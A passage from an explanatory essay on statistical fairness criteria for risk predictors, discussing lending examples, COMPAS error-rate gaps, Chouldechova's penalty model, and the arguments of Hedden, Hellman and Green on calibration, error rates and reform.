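The redlining lender has exactly equal predictive values across groups. A lender who looks at income makes three times as many loans to group B and refuses far fewer good applicants, but its positive predictive values differ by almost 6 points between groups. An auditor who checked only predictive values would pass the redlining lender and question the one who looks at income.

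A lender can also make predictive values equal by discarding information about one group alone. In the earlier examples, a cut-off of 0.6 gave a PPV and an NPV of 80% for group A and 90% for group C, whose members were easier to judge. Suppose the lender switches to a cruder credit file for group C. Out of 300 applicants from C, it used to accept 90, of whom 81 repaid, and it now accepts 70, of whom 56 repay. Both of C's predictive values fall to 80%, matching A's, and 25 fewer creditworthy applicants get loans.

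Few defenders of calibration claim that it is enough for fairness. Hedden thinks that fairness probably also depends on how a predictor works internally, such as whether it uses group membership or proxies for it. In the redlining case, an auditor could check what information the lender had and whether using it would have separated good risks from bad ones. Comparing error rates is a less direct check. The lender serves 89% of group A's creditworthy applicants and 33% of group B's, but differing base rates also produce gaps in error rates.

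### The penalty for people who would not reoffend

Chouldechova uses a penalty model to calculate how a gap in error rates affects time in custody. Everyone labeled high-risk gets the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the gap in average penalty between groups is therefore the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. For COMPAS, with a maximum of a year in custody and a minimum of none, this came to 2.6 months.

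Making predictive values exactly equal would have increased the gap. The false positive rates in that case, calculated earlier, would have been 55% and 18%. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would then have spent 4.4 months longer in custody on average than white defendants. A supporter of equal predictive values has to explain to those Black defendants why an equally reliable label is worth more to them than the extra time in custody.

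Chouldechova tested whether differences between the defendants, such as possibly longer criminal records among Black defendants, explained the gap in high-risk labels. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high. The gap also persisted among people charged only with misdemeanours.

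She then replaced the two-level penalty with one that rose evenly with the ten-point score, and applied sentencing ranges modelled on Pennsylvania's guidelines. Black defendants still received longer average sentences than white defendants with the same outcome, except for the most serious charges, where there were too few cases to tell. A court therefore can't avoid the problem just by using scores instead of labels.

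If PPV must stay equal, a designer can still equalise one error rate, but only by making the other much worse. Chouldechova calculates that holding PPV for Black defendants at the white figure of 59% and also matching the white false positive rate would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. She suggests that at least in some cases it may be better to let PPVs differ, although her own definition made equal PPV a standard criterion.

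In the coin case, room B's false positive rate was 10 points higher than room A's, so people in room B whose coins landed tails would bear more of any penalty for a wrong prediction of heads. Hedden would say that nobody treated them unfairly because of their room. The penalty model identifies who bears the penalties for mistakes, but whether those people can complain of unfairness depends on why their group has more people whose risk looks high, and on whether the penalty is justified at all.

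### Believing and acting

Hellman's distinction between belief and action explains why each side in the COMPAS dispute could think its own measure was obviously right. Predictive values help a judge decide what to believe about a defendant, but what she should do also depends on how bad it is to jail someone harmless and how bad it is to release someone dangerous. Two judges who weigh those harms differently could agree that a defendant has a 60% chance of reoffending and still make opposite decisions.

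Hellman therefore looks at how a tool balances the two kinds of mistake. As Hedden reports it, her measure is the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, and the idea is that fairness gives each kind of mistake the same relative weight in every group. For COMPAS, the ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. Relative to the rate of missed reoffenders, the rate of false alarms was about three times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

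In Hedden's example the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, even though the predictor uses the same cut-off for everyone and so gives the two mistakes the same weight in both rooms. The example would refute the claim that fairness requires equal ratios, but Hellman treats unequal ratios only as possible evidence of unfairness. It does show that this evidence can be misleading, because a difference in spread can produce unequal ratios without any double standard.

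The distinction between belief and action also weakens Northpointe's argument without refuting it. A label that justifies the same belief about everyone who receives it removes one source of unfair treatment. But the action that follows may still be unfair, and a defendant who complains about being jailed is complaining about the action.

### Changing what the prediction leads to

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that both sides focus too narrowly on the moment of decision. He calls the defence of sufficiency the "fair contest" response, because it requires only that a court judge every defendant by the same standard, the likelihood of reoffending. He objects that this defence treats risk as a neutral fact about a person, although past and present discrimination has helped create the conditions in which Black Americans face a higher risk of committing crimes.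 He also objects that it leaves out the effects of detention, including a greater chance of conviction and worse job prospects.

His test case is a perfect predictor, which has equal predictive values and equal error rates across groups. With the base rates in the Broward County data, it would label 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants as future reoffenders. If a court detained everyone with the label, it would punish Black communities for conditions unjustly imposed on them, even though the tool would satisfy every fairness criterion discussed here.

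Green also rejects the reply that we should measure the trade-offs between criteria and choose openly. He calls this the "formalism" response and objects that its proponents assume the only options are to release or detain. Following work on equality by Elizabeth Anderson, Martha Minow and Joseph Fishkin, he proposes two other kinds of reform. One reduces the difference in risk between groups before anyone reaches court, for example through education, welfare and housing. The other reduces the harm of being judged high risk, by detaining fewer people or offering them support. He reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending.

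In Chouldechova's penalty model, cutting the maximum penalty from a year to six months reduces the 2.6-month gap to 1.3 months. The court doesn't have to change the tool, its cut-off or its predictive values.

Better schools won't help a judge who has to decide a defendant's case today. A bank or a company that sells a risk score usually can't change sentencing law. Green would still use the statistical criteria where the disparities in the data don't reflect a social hierarchy and the decisions don't make one worse, but he expects this to be uncommon in high-stakes decisions.

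Hedden starts from an opposing view but reaches a practical conclusion similar to Green's. He compares a predictive algorithm to a congestion charge, which cuts traffic but costs poor drivers a larger share of their income. The best response may be to keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners, rather than try to solve both problems with one policy. Likewise, a society might keep an accurate predictor and change bail law, or pay reparations. Hedden and Green disagree about whether to call the predictor fair in the meantime. Hedden would call it fair if its scores are calibrated and nothing else about it is unfair, though he agrees that there may still be good reason to modify or abandon it. Green thinks that the word "fair" helps make an unjust policy look legitimate.

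### Attempts at reconciliation

Some philosophers still try to reconcile statistical fairness criteria that seem to conflict, and Hu lists Fabian Beigang and Sune Holm among them. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart 2024) proposes a weaker form of calibration called Spanning, which every calibrated score meets and which keeps some of calibration's interesting properties. Spanning is compatible with equalized odds (equal error rates across groups) even in nontrivial cases, unlike calibration and other prominent ways of relaxing it.

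Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem implies that when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a score that meets both Spanning and equalized odds cannot be calibrated within groups. The same number will therefore correspond to different risks for at least some people who receive it. Anyone persuaded by Northpointe's argument would see this as conceding the point in dispute.
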